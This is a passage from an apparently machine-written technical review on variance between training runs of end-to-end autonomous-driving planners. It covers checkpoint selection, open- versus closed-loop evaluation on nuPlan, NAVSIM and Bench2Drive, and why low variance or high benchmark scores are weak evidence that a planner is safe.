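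Behl and colleagues also tested the best CILRS checkpoint that its developers had released. It succeeded on 59 per cent of drives in regular traffic, compared with 24 to 40 per cent for the five retrained checkpoints. The code was the same, but the developers had not released the exact training data, which may explain the gap. A difference between two datasets collected in much the same way can apparently matter more than the difference between seeds, so the spread across seeds probably understates how much an independently rebuilt planner would differ from the original.

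### Which epoch to stop at

Klingner and colleagues trained TransFuser twice on the same 160,000 images with different seeds. After the final epoch, one checkpoint had a driving score of 26.3 and the other 17.5. The seed may not explain this gap, because with the test noise they measured, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about one time in eight if each was tested once.

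The driving score on the test routes also varied widely within a single run, from about 5 to 35 across saved checkpoints, and the variation did not shrink towards the end of training. Test noise, with a standard deviation of about 4, is too small to explain all of this variation. Block and colleagues had seen the same kind of instability in their walking robots.

When Klingner and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint with 22 short validation routes, the two seeds scored 26.3 and 26.5. When they used 160 very short routes instead, the seeds scored 32.7 and 13.7. The gap between the seeds was therefore 0.2 or 19.0 points, depending on how the checkpoints were chosen. A training recipe has to include the rule for choosing a checkpoint for "two seeds of the same recipe" to be well defined.

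### The same four runs in open and closed loop

Li and colleagues' nuPlan experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested the same training runs in several ways. They trained the Pluto planner with four seeds and scored it on 1,118 recorded scenes. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded motion. In the reactive version, a simple traffic model controls them, so they can slow down for the planner's car.

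For each run, Li and colleagues kept the epoch with the best closed-loop score. In their main results they made this choice on the same scenes that they used for the final score. That raises the scores, and it can also shrink the spread, because a weak run gets a chance to present its luckiest epoch. They repeated the choice on a separate set of scenes, which makes it possible to see the effect:

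| How the epoch was chosen | Non-reactive: range | Non-reactive: SD | Reactive: range | Reactive: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the test scenes | 89.3 to 90.3 | 0.4 | 79.3 to 81.6 | 1.0 |
| On separate scenes | 88.7 to 90.3 | 0.7 | 78.8 to 81.6 | 1.3 |

The second row gives the fairer comparison. In both rows the spread is about twice as large when the traffic reacts. This fits the idea that feedback amplifies small differences, since reactive traffic adds a second source of feedback. But four runs are too few to be sure, because even if the true spreads were equal, the measured spreads would differ by at least the ratio in the second row nearly one time in three.

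Li and colleagues also broke the scores down by nuPlan's 14 scene types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. In the open-loop test, the best and worst of the four checkpoints differed by at most about 2 points, and only in a few scene types. In closed loop, they differed in nearly every type, and the largest gaps exceeded 10 points.

Some of that striking contrast may be due to chance, because most types contain only 50 to 100 scenes, and two contain just 14 and 15. If four equally good checkpoints each failed 10 per cent of scenes at random, the best and worst would typically differ by about 6 points in a type with 100 scenes and by about 16 in a type with 14. A 10-point gap therefore suggests a real difference in a large type but is very weak evidence of one in a small type. The open-loop score is less affected by this kind of chance because it isn't pass or fail.

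The scene-by-scene collision results are more informative than the averages. One Pluto checkpoint had a collision failure in 42 of the 1,118 scenes and another in 43, but only 23 of those scenes were the same. The first checkpoint alone failed in 19 scenes, and the second alone in 20. Replacing one with the other would leave the number of collision failures almost unchanged, but about half of them would occur in different scenes.

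Most of these failures disappeared when the planner alternated between the two checkpoints from one planning step to the next, the method that stopped the car in front of the parked vehicle. Of the 39 scenes where only one checkpoint had failed, the alternating planner failed in 9. It also failed in all 23 scenes where both had failed, and in 4 where neither had. Across all pairs of seeds, alternating raised the score by an average of 0.85 points. When Li and colleagues alternated checkpoints from different epochs of a single run, the gain was 0.20, which suggests that separate runs differ in more useful ways than neighbouring epochs do.

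### Collisions vary more than distances

Rare events cause problems even when planners are tested without feedback. *PRISM* (Havrylov, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained an end-to-end network called VAD three times and tested it in open loop on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives with camera images. It measured the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position after three seconds, and how often the plan would have led to a collision. It did the same for four variants of the network that received extra guidance during training.

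| Network | Distance at 3 s (m) | Collision rate at 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 1.17 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.29 |
| Variant 1: guidance on road users and lanes | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.30 |
| Variant 2: guidance on the car's own plan | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.11 |
| Variant 3: both kinds of guidance | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.09 |
| Variant 4: both, without a language model's text encoder | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.18 |

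The standard deviation of the distance is between 2 and 9 per cent of its mean, compared with between 21 and 42 per cent for the collision rate. Both measures come from the same runs, scenes and checkpoints. Closed-loop feedback can't explain the difference, because the plan doesn't move the car in either case.

Part of the variation between runs is chance variation in the number of collisions. If a test produces N collisions on average and they occur independently, the count has a standard deviation of √N, or 1/√N as a share of the mean. About 5,100 scenes in the nuScenes validation data have a complete three-second future, so a rate of 1.10 per cent corresponds to about 56 collisions. Chance alone would then give a spread of about 7.5 collisions, or 0.15 percentage points. VAD's observed spread was about twice that. However, neighbouring scenes come from the same drive, so the same error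 at one junction can produce several collisions in a row and increase the spread.

Because the collision rates varied so much, Havrylov and colleagues relied mainly on the distance to compare their networks. This was statistically sensible but awkward, because the collision rate matters most for safety and was the quantity they could measure least reliably.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, had the same difficulty on the same dataset. Their method directs a network's attention to things that hardly move, such as a waiting pedestrian. The full method produced 18 collisions, 42 per cent fewer than the 31 produced by a version without its main component. The probability of a difference at least this large by chance was 0.09, and that calculation covers only one training run of each version. They described the result as directional.

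### Three seeds near the top of Bench2Drive

*MOVER* also includes one of the more careful seed comparisons in closed loop. Its developers added their method to an existing planner for CARLA and trained the result with three seeds. They did the same for two control versions, one in which the new component gave every part of the scene equal weight and one with further training but no new component. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the driving scores were:

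| Version | Mean driving score | SD over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.52 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights | 95.92 | 0.40 |
| Further training only | 95.58 | 0.42 |

The full method scored higher than the equal-we  version with all three seeds, by 0.60 points on average. The 95 per cent interval for that gain runs from −0.47 to 1.67, so *MOVER* does not claim it is significant. Given the spreads in the table, reliably detecting a true gain of 0.60 would take about thirteen runs of each version if the seeds were not paired.

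*MOVER* reports a score of 95.35 for the unmodified planner it started from, whose developers had published a mean of 96.34 over three seeds. This difference of about one point is another hint that such scores are unsteady, and it is larger than the improvement either team could hope to measure with three seeds.

The spread of half a point is much smaller than the 6 points for CILRS, partly because a planner that averages 96.5 out of 100 fails so few routes that most checkpoints are bound to score close together. The three seeds also appear to share the same starting planner and differ only in the further training. If so, their spread understates the variance between planners trained from scratch.

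### Is the spread really larger in closed loop?

The older closed-loop planners look far less consistent than the newer ones when the results are compared side by side. The last column gives the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Source | Planner and measure | Seeds | Mean | Observed SD | Interval for the true SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
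| Codevilla and colleagues | CILRS with ImageNet weights, success in dense traffic (%) | 12 | not given | 6.2 (if in squared points) | 4.4 to 10.5 |
| Behl and colleagues | CILRS, overall success (%) | 5 | 25.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 to 17.8 |
| Behl and colleagues | Hybrid, overall success (%) | 5 | 58.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| Klingner and colleagues | TransFuser, final epoch, driving score | 2 | 21.9 | 6.2 | 2.8 upwards |
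| Li and colleagues | Pluto, non-reactive nuPlan score | 4 | 89.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Pluto, reactive nuPlan score | 4 | 79.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| Havrylov and colleagues | VAD, open-loop distance at 3 s (m) | 3 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| Havrylov and colleagues | VAD, open-loop collision rate at 3 s (%) | 3 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 1.8 |
| *MOVER* | Full method, Bench2Drive driving score | 3 | 96.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 to 4.1 |

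These figures don't give a fair ranking of the planners, because they use different measures. A success rate counts each drive as a pass or a fail, a driving score gives partial credit, and a distance in metres has no upper limit. The older planners also drove much worse. Chance can change a planner's results most when it passes about half its routes, and very little when it passes nearly all of them.

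The spread in scores also depends on the number of test cases. Suppose again that some cases are toss-ups for each new checkpoint and the rest never change, this time with one toss-up in ten. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the success rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across checkpoints. On NAVSIM's roughly 12,000 scenes, a score that was either 0 or 100 in each scene would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The checkpoints would be equally inconsistent on both benchmarks, but the NAVSIM spread would be more than seven times smaller. A smaller spread in NAVSIM scores than in CARLA scores therefore doesn't by itself show that closed-loop driving is less consistent.

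The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the top of the NAVSIM ranking. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 PDMS for a planner that generates 64 candidate paths and picks the one it expects to score highest. *Driving on Registers* had reported 94.6. If a tenth of the scenes were toss-ups, a gap of 0.1 would not be evidence that either planner is better. The real noise could be smaller, because plans get partial credit and the true share of toss-ups may be much lower, but nobody can work it out from the two averages.

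A fairer measure would be the share of cases whose result changes from one seed to the next. Of the studies here, only the one with Pluto allows this calculation. The collision result differed between two checkpoints in 39 of 1,118 scenes, or 3.5 per cent. The same figure for NAVSIM and Bench2Drive planners would be more informative than another table of averages, and developers who have trained several seeds and kept the results for each scene already have the data to calculate it.

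The limited evidence suggests that training runs differ more in closed loop than in open loop. The Pluto runs were almost indistinguishable in open loop, differed somewhat when the planner controlled the car, and differed more when the traffic reacted. These comparisons use the same planner and training runs throughout, unlike the comparison across studies. The case is stronger for rare events, because counting statistics guarantee a larger relative spread when a test contains few failures. Both effects apply to the collisions that matter most to a safety engineer, which are rare and depend on how the car has driven up to that point.

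### What usually gets published

Many papers report no spread between training runs. Havrylov and colleagues complain that papers on end-to-end driving commonly report a single number without explaining how the researchers chose the run. They cite four well-known papers as examples but don't count how many in the field do this. Practice can be mixed even within one paper. *MOVER* uses three seeds for its closed-loop test but one for its open-loop results on nuScenes.

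Where a paper does give a standard deviation, it may measure only test noise. Behl and colleagues noted that CARLA researchers usually tested one checkpoint several times and reported the spread of those tests. A "± 2" in such a table therefore doesn't show how much the score would change if the planner were trained again.

Other tables list the best of several runs. In one comparison with earlier planners, Codevilla and colleagues listed the best of five seeds, and said so. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7 points with the spread that Behl and colleagues found for CILRS. In the five runs by Behl and colleagues, the best seed scored 8.4 points above the average.

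Choosing the best run is reasonable if that checkpoint will be deployed. But its score on the test used to select it is too high because part of its advantage was luck, and measuring how much requires testing it on new routes. The best score from five runs is also a misleading description of the training method, since the next run will probably do worse.

Training time is the main obstacle to measuring this variation more precisely. A full 60-epoch training run of VAD took Havrylov and colleagues about twelve days on two Nvidia A100 processors, so they stopped every run at 35 epochs, or roughly a week. At that rate, training a single recipe with twenty seeds would occupy both processors for more than four months, and the true spread could still be 50% larger than the spread measured across those twenty runs.

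## Does low variance between runs show that a planner is reliable?

A developer who trains a planner three times and gets almost the same score each time has good reason to be pleased. It is tempting to go further and treat the agreement as a sign that the car will drive reliably. The full argument has four steps:

1. Several checkpoints, trained from one recipe with different seeds, get nearly the same score.
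2. So the score does not depend on the luck of a single training run.
3. So the checkpoint in the car, and later ones from the same recipe, will behave as the tested ones did.
4. So the planner will be reliable on the road.

The argument that low variance between training runs shows a planner is reliable mixes three conclusions: that a reported improvement is not luck, that retraining is predictable, and that the car is safe. Low variance supports some of these much more strongly than others.

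Three recent papers report small spreads between training runs without claiming that these show a planner is safe. Ang and colleagues trained their planner CLOVER three times, got NAVSIM scores of 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492, and used the result "only to verify run-to-run stability". Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NativeDrive*, repeated their training to see "whether the gains persist across runs". In *MOVER*, Li and colleagues beat their control versions with every seed but wrote that this was "not a closed-loop safety gain", since they had infraction counts for only one checkpoint. A developer writing a safety case would still have an obvious reason to treat small spreads as evidence of safety.

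### Is the improvement luck?

Repeated training is well suited to this question. The planner that Fan and colleagues built works from camera images. During training, the network also practises redrawing the front-camera image as a simplified picture of road, vehicles and other categories. The researchers compared this exercise with two others, predicting the simplified picture one second ahead and predicting the camera image one second ahead. The NAVSIM scores were:

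| Extra exercise during training | Seed 41 | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.21 | 88.11 | 88.37 | 88.23 |
| Simplified picture, now | 88.44 | 88.82 | 88.65 | 88.64 |
| Simplified picture, in one second | 88.39 | 88.67 | 88.45 | 88.50 |
| Camera image, in one second | 88.47 | 88.40 | 88.62 | 88.50 |

The main results in the paper match seed 42, which gave the full planner its best score and the version without an exercise its worst. The headline gain is therefore 0.71 points, while the average gain is 0.41. Treating the six runs as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.78 for the average gain. The improvement is probably real, but little more than half as large as the headline figure.

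With seed 42, predicting the simplified picture beat predicting the camera image by 0.27 points, and Fan and colleagues suggested that scene structure is more useful to learn to predict than detailed appearance. But over three seeds, the two averages are the same. Although the spread between seeds was below 0.2 points for every version, it was enough to produce a finding that didn't hold up.

### Will the next run score the same?

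If scores are normally distributed across seeds, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next run is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of runs so far, s is their standard deviation and t comes from Student's distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, the whole multiplier of s is about 5. The next run of the planner from Fan and colleagues could score anywhere from 87.7 to 89.6, which includes scores below the average without any extra exercise. For MOVER on Bench2Drive, the interval runs from 93.3 to 99.8. For CLOVER it is only 0.04 points either side of the mean.

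These intervals apply only if nothing changes except the seed. In practice, developers retrain because they have new data or a new idea, and the spread between seeds does not show how the training recipe responds to such changes. When Ang and colleagues cut the number of CLOVER's candidate paths from 64 to 32, the score fell by 0.6 points, about forty times the gap between their best and worst seeds. CLOVER normally alternates between training its path generator and training the scorer that ranks the paths. When the researchers updated both at once, the score fell below 10. An engineer would notice that collapse immediately, but could more easily miss a loss of half a point on a few kinds of junction.

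Comparing runs with different seeds also can't reveal an error that all the runs share. For NAVSIM's second version, Ang and colleagues added a step that keeps the chosen path close to a steadier reference path. They tested combinations of the step's three settings on what they call the "validation/evaluation split", apparently the same scenes as the final test, and kept the one with the highest score. Any gain from fitting the settings to those scenes applies to all three seeds, so the scores can agree and still all be slightly too high.

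### Eleven failures, three times

Suppose a developer tests three checkpoints on Bench2Drive's 220 routes and each fails 11. Each has a success rate of 95 per cent, so the spread is zero. The failures could still fall in very different places:

| | All fail the same routes | No route fails twice |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per checkpoint | 11, 11, 11 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Standard deviation of the success rate | 0 | 0 |
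| Routes that at least one checkpoint fails | 11 | 33 |
| Routes that all three fail | 11 | 0 |

If every checkpoint fails the same 11 routes, the cause is probably something the checkpoints share, such as the data or the architecture. Training a fourth checkpoint won't remove it. Testing any one checkpoint will at least reveal all 11 routes.

If the three checkpoints all fail on different routes, the results on 33 routes depend on the seed. Each checkpoint fails on 11 of these routes and passes the other 22, so testing only one checkpoint reveals a third of the known failures. A fourth checkpoint would probably fail on routes that the first three passed, because no two checkpoints have yet failed on the same route.

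The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer has to compare the routes. A simple measure for two checkpoints A and B is

overlap(A, B) = routes that both fail / routes that at least one fails

averaged over all pairs. If the same 11 routes fail, each pair gives 11/11 = 1. If the failures are disjoint, each pair gives 0/22 = 0. For comparison, two checkpoints that each failed 11 of 220 routes at random would share about half a route on average, an overlap of roughly 0.03.

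The two Pluto checkpoints, with 42 and 43 collision failures, both failed in 23 of the 62 scenes where at least one failed. This is an overlap of 0.37, compared with about 0.02 if failures were random. Pluto therefore seems to have some failures that would recur after retraining and others that change with the seed. In a noisy simulator such as CARLA, the developer should also test each checkpoint twice and calculate its overlap with itself. If a checkpoint fails equally often in both tests but repeats only 60 per cent of its failures, its overlap with itself is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, so an overlap of 0.4 between seeds is close to the highest expected value.

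*MOVER* reports average results for its three checkpoints but not whether they failed on the same routes. Their mean success rate was 89.85 per cent, which corresponds to 67 failures in 660 drives. Those failures could involve as few as 23 different routes or as many as 67.

Published results suggest that related planners share a failure in giving way. Bench2Drive also reports success by type of skill, and Li and colleagues give these figures for one MOVER checkpoint. It succeeded on 50 per cent of the routes that require the car to give way and on at least 85 per cent for each of the other four skills. BridgeDrive, the planner that MOVER builds on, also averaged exactly 50 per cent for giving way over three seeds. An earlier BridgeDrive, trained on demonstrations from a different expert program, had the same 50 per cent, although its success at overtaking was only 67 per cent, compared with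 96 per cent for the later version. Better demonstrations seem to have improved overtaking but not giving way. The category is small enough that the matching scores could be a coincidence, and the percentages don't show whether the same routes failed each time, but a developer should check that before training another seed.

### When the spread is suspiciously small

A very small spread in the number of failures between training runs may be a sign that the same routes tend to fail each time. Suppose that 33 routes each have an independent one-in-three chance of failing with every new seed. The number of failures would then have a standard deviation of 2.7, and three checkpoints trained with different seeds would all have the same number of failures only about one time in 80.

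The same reasoning applies to CLOVER. Its drivable-area score of 99.0 means that it leaves the road in about 121 of 12,146 scenes. If these failures occurred at random with each seed, the overall score would have a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 points, depending on how often each scene fails. The observed standard deviation across three runs was 0.007. Random failures would produce a figure that low only about one time in a hundred, so most of the failures probably recur in the same scenes.

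CLOVER may well have proposed paths that stay on the road in those scenes. The best of its 64 proposed paths, picked in hindsight, would score 99.4 on average, so most of the lost points come from choosing the wrong path. If the training runs share the same failures, the scorer makes similar mistakes whatever the seed, and a developer can work on correcting them.

The small spread between runs has two other possible explanations. Ang and colleagues train CLOVER in two stages but don't specify whether all three runs in the seed test repeated both. If the runs shared a first stage, their checkpoints would be unusually alike. It is also possible for runs to have similar numbers of failures but in mostly different scenes. This could happen if the same training recipe produced some checkpoints that drive boldly and others that drive timidly, like the two that Codevilla and colleagues compared.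 A small spread therefore can't replace comparing failures scene by scene.

### Situations outside the test

Even a complete list of failures covers only the situations in the test. At the left turn, a motorcycle could be following close behind the van, hidden from view. If the training data contains nothing similar, all three checkpoints may start to turn as soon as the van has passed. If the test has no such motorcycle either, the checkpoints will agree with one another and pass the test.

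The checkpoints could also react differently to the motorcycle. The 50 image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues agreed closely on ordinary photographs but differed widely on pixelated ones. A small spread in familiar conditions doesn't rule out either outcome.

Agreement between training runs also doesn't show that a planner drives steadily. The three seeds agreed to within 0.02 points on the first version of the NAVSIM score, but that version doesn't measure whether plans made at successive moments are consistent. The second version does, through a term called extended comfort. Without the steadier reference path, CLOVER scored 35.0 out of 100 on this term, while the much older TransFuser scored 87.2. Ang and colleagues attribute the low score to the planner switching between candidate paths with nearly equal scores. At a junction, for example, it could plan to go and a moment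 later plan to wait. Adding the reference path raised CLOVER's extended comfort score to 75.5.

### What other seeds add to a safety case

If the claim concerns checkpoint A alone, a developer can test A itself. The scores of B and C are not direct evidence for the claim, but those checkpoints are useful for finding out whether the tests can detect differences that matter.

Suppose that checkpoints A, B and C pass every simulated left turn in the acceptance test. The developer then looks for turns where their plans differ most and finds that B's decision to turn depends on how far away oncoming traffic is, while A's depends on how soon it will arrive. When a van approaches at 80 km/h, B turns in front of it. B passed the acceptance test, so the test evidently includes too few fast vehicles, and A's pass was weaker evidence than it seemed. A may be fine, but the developer discovered the gap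 in the test only by training B.

Results from other seeds also show where A may have passed narrowly. In the example with disjoint failures, A succeeded on 209 routes, including 22 where another checkpoint failed. Those 22 are good ones to retest with slightly different gaps, speeds and weather.

A developer may instead want to make a claim about the training recipe, so that later checkpoints need less testing. The safety case then needs a bound on the worst run that the recipe is likely to produce, rather than an average over seeds. A recipe that yields nineteen good checkpoints and one dangerous one has a respectable average, but every car in the fleet might get the dangerous one.

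Setting a lower bound on the scores of future training runs takes many runs. After k runs, the chance that the next run scores below all of them is 1/(k + 1), whatever the distribution, as long as the runs are independent and the training recipe stays the same. The chance is one in four after three runs and one in six after five. To be 95 per cent confident that at most one future run in twenty will fall below the worst so far, a developer needs 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Training CLOVER once took Ang and colleagues four to five days on four Nvidia A100 processors. At that rate, 59 runs would occupy the same equipment for eight to ten months.

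Assuming a normal distribution reduces the number of training runs needed, but the assumption is least trustworthy for the rare bad run that the bound is meant to cover. Testing each new checkpoint thoroughly before release, and making no claim about the training recipe, will often take less work.

### Shipping the best of several runs

A developer who has trained five checkpoints will naturally want to ship the best one, though part of its winning score is luck. If all the checkpoints are equally good, the winner is simply the luckiest. With normally distributed luck, its score is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high for the best of three, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. If the checkpoints also differ in quality, the expected excess is

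c × σ²(luck) / √(σ²(quality) + σ²(luck))

where c is the figure for that number of runs (0.85 for three). When luck makes up only a small part of the spread, most of the winner's lead is real.

A developer should choose a checkpoint on one set of routes and measure its success rate on another. Suppose three checkpoints each have a 90 per cent chance of success on any route, and the developer tests them on 220 routes. Each measured success rate has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the highest of the three averages about 91.7 per cent. On 220 new routes, the chosen checkpoint averages 90 per cent, because its higher score on the first set was due to luck. The developer should report the second figure in the safety case.

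Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh routes works only if the new result doesn't influence the choice. A developer who dislikes the result and switches to the runner-up has used the fresh routes for selection and needs a third set. Repeating the old routes with new random events in the simulator removes only part of the luck, since a checkpoint may happen to suit those routes, and repeating the test on NAVSIM removes none of it.

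The headline score in *NativeDrive* is the best of its three seeds and 0.18 points above their mean, close to one standard deviation. The paper doesn't say that its developers chose the seed for its score, and it could be the best by chance. Either way, a reader who sees only the headline score will overestimate the planner's average score across the three seeds.

*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes for nuPlan planners fairly. It reports average scores for its own planner and two rivals, each trained with the same five seeds, "without seed selection or ensembling". Its planner averaged 85.62, and the rivals averaged 84.31 and 81.60.

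Fan and colleagues also report a much stronger form of selection, which they clearly label. The planner proposed six paths in every scene, and they counted only the one that scored best, which raised the result from 88.8 to 93.8. A car can't choose this way because the true score depends on what other road users do next. The higher figure therefore describes what a perfect selector could achieve with those paths.

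### The best case for low variance

High variance is still a serious warning. If one seed succeeds on twice as many routes as another, as happened with CILRS, we can learn very little about one checkpoint by testing another. Low variance at least rules out a training recipe whose typical results vary widely between seeds.

Low variance between runs also makes deterioration easier to notice. By the earlier rule for comparing two recipes, a developer whose planner has MOVER's spread of 0.65 points needs about two runs before a change and two after it to detect a drop of two points, provided the spread is already well known. With the spread of 6.2 points found for CILRS, the developer would need about 154 runs before and 154 after. Predictable retraining therefore contributes to safety over time, because developers have to detect a regression before they can fix it.

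Fixes are also easier to test when a failure occurs in every training run. An engineer can reproduce the failure, change the data, retrain and check whether it is gone. If a failure occurs only with some seeds, its absence after retraining may be due to the seed rather than the change in data.

Showing that a learned planner's checkpoint with a given score drives safely requires separate evidence, however many similar checkpoints there are. The same is true in manufacturing, where consistency is routinely used to accept products. A factory can accept a whole batch of brake discs when a measured sample varies little because it has separate evidence that a disc of the specified thickness and material will stop the car. The low variance is evidence that the other discs are like the ones it measured.

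### When the argument works

Low variance can support a claim about deployment if the developer can also show the following:

- The runs were independent from the start, there were enough of them to bound the worst one, and they varied everything that will vary in later retraining, including the data.
- The checkpoints behave alike scene by scene, and the developer has examined the failures they share.
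- The tests cover the operational design domain and can tell a dangerous checkpoint from a sound one. The developer could check this by including some deliberately faulty checkpoints.
- The worst checkpoint, measured on routes that played no part in choosing it, still meets the safety target.

Good tests and a sufficiently low failure rate would be evidence that checkpoint A is reliable, even if the developer had never trained another checkpoint. Agreement between runs is a reason to expect checkpoint B to be reliable too, but only while the training recipe stays within the range of changes the developer has tried.

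## Why does a high benchmark score not show that a planner is safe?

The best planners now score within a point of the human drivers on NAVSIM and above 96 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. Such scores are accurate if the developer measured them on scenes that played no part in choosing the checkpoint and other seeds do about as well, but they may still be weak evidence of safety. The benchmark may reward something other than safe driving. Its scenes may resemble the training data, or the decisions that cause accidents may have little effect on its average score. It is also far too short to include the worst accidents, which are rare.

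### Staying close to the recorded drive

For years, researchers mostly tested end-to-end networks in open loop, by measuring their error on recorded drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked whether this error predicts how well a network drives. They trained a varied set of networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, while a hand-written program controlled the throttle and brake. A network's steering error was only weakly related to how well it drove, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

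One reason is that an average error doesn't show the pattern of the errors. A network that steers slightly too far left and then slightly too far right wobbles along the lane, while one that makes equally large errors but always to the left eventually crashes. How well errors predicted driving quality also depended on the camera. Errors on images from cameras turned to the side were better predictors than errors on images from the front camera, probably because the side images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course.

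On nuPlan, planners ranked differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the open-loop ranking in the 2023 nuPlan challenge did poorly in closed loop. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful relation between a planner's distance from the recorded path and how well it drove in closed loop. One of their planners got a high open-loop score by following the centre of a lane and largely ignoring other road users.

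In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues went further in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by testing a network with no cameras. It receives only the car's own motion (speed, acceleration and rate of turn) and the route instruction. They compared it on nuScenes with two well-known camera networks, VAD and UniAD, which also receive the car's motion. The figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

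| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Plans with a collision (%) | Plans that cross the kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

The network without cameras matched the others on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. Nearly three quarters of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where the car's current motion is a good predictor of where it will go in the next few seconds. When VAD was given blank images, it stopped detecting anything, but its plans hardly changed. UniAD had a clear advantage from seeing the road only on the measure in the last column, which the study added.

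### A high NAVSIM score without seeing the traffic

NAVSIM uses harder scenes and the PDM score to make it harder for a planner to score well without perceiving the scene. A simple network given only the car's own motion scores just 66.4 on it. But *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found another way to score well without perceiving the scene.

They took the network from *Driving on Registers* and replaced its camera images with memories. From each drive in the training data, they stored a compressed version of the images together with the car's position and heading. During the test, the planner retrieves up to ten memories recorded within 20 metres of its current position. These can include the lanes, a pedestrian crossing and perhaps how busy the street usually is. They can't include the van that is approaching now. Löwens and colleagues then compared three versions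 of the planner:

| What the planner receives | NAVSIM (PDMS) | Bench2Drive (DS) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and own motion | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories and own motion | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Own motion only | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, seeing the current traffic raised the score by only 2.6 points. In most of the examined scenes where the memory planner stopped for a red light or a crossing, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking for four seconds. It also drove more cautiously than the camera version, so it made less progress but avoided collisions. At the left turn, if the human driver was already slowing down for the van, a planner could score nearly full marks without detecting the van.

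Bench2Drive gives no such hint, because the car starts every route at a standstill. The memory planner still completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes of one motorway situation, where the planner could succeed by slowing down every time before the place where another car merges.

A smaller experiment shows the effect of closed-loop driving more directly. Löwens and colleagues ran the same checkpoints in RealEngine, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. On 14 NAVSIM scenes, the memory planner scored 87.1 in open loop and 72.3 in closed loop, while the camera planner scored 86.6 and 88.2. When the simulator inserted extra road users, both did badly, but the memory planner scored 28.1, about half the camera planner's 53.8. A few dozen scenes are a small sample, though the open-loop and closed-loop tests on the 14 scenes used identical scenes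 and networks.

A camera planner with a NAVSIM score of 91 may still react well to the van and other traffic, but the score can't establish that, because a planner that never saw the van can get the same score.

### Does a better NAVSIM score mean better closed-loop driving?

A score can describe a planner's understanding poorly and still identify the better driver. To find out whether NAVSIM's score does, Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean both benchmarks ranked the planners in the same order. For seven planners with published distances from the human path, the rank correlation between that distance and the driving score was −0.36. It would be −1 if distance were a perfect guide, and with so few planners −0.36 could easily be chance.

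The PDM score is therefore a much better guide than distance, but with only eight planners, a rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the difference between weak and strong planners, while a developer choosing among current planners needs the score to rank the strong ones correctly. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.6, and five planners in random order would reach that about one time in six.

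The correlation is not yet firmly established, because adding one planner lowers it from 0.90 to 0.58. That planner, the camera version that Löwens and colleagues tested, would rank first of nine on NAVSIM and seventh on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues had a reason for excluding planners like this one, whose configuration differs between the two benchmarks. It was designed for NAVSIM and another team adapted it to CARLA, so its Bench2Drive score may be lower than it could be.

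One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since slow driving loses points in closed loop, but their own data make that explanation doubtful. The version of the driving score they used for this comparison does not count slow driving, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than the two planners ranked above it. They also report that the driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model, so part of the gap of 7 to 9 points may be due to chance.

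For a safety argument, the individual terms of the benchmark score matter more than the total. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop driving score. The collision term, which is the closest to safety, was the weakest predictor, with a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the term barely distinguished them.

Open-loop error may be more informative when planners share a design. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which it predicted closed-loop failures among planners with the same architecture, but not across different architectures.

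### Streets the planner already knows

NAVSIM's training and test scenes come from different recordings of largely the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Its new split assigns whole districts of each of the four cities to training, validation or testing, which reduces the overlap to 0.2 per cent.

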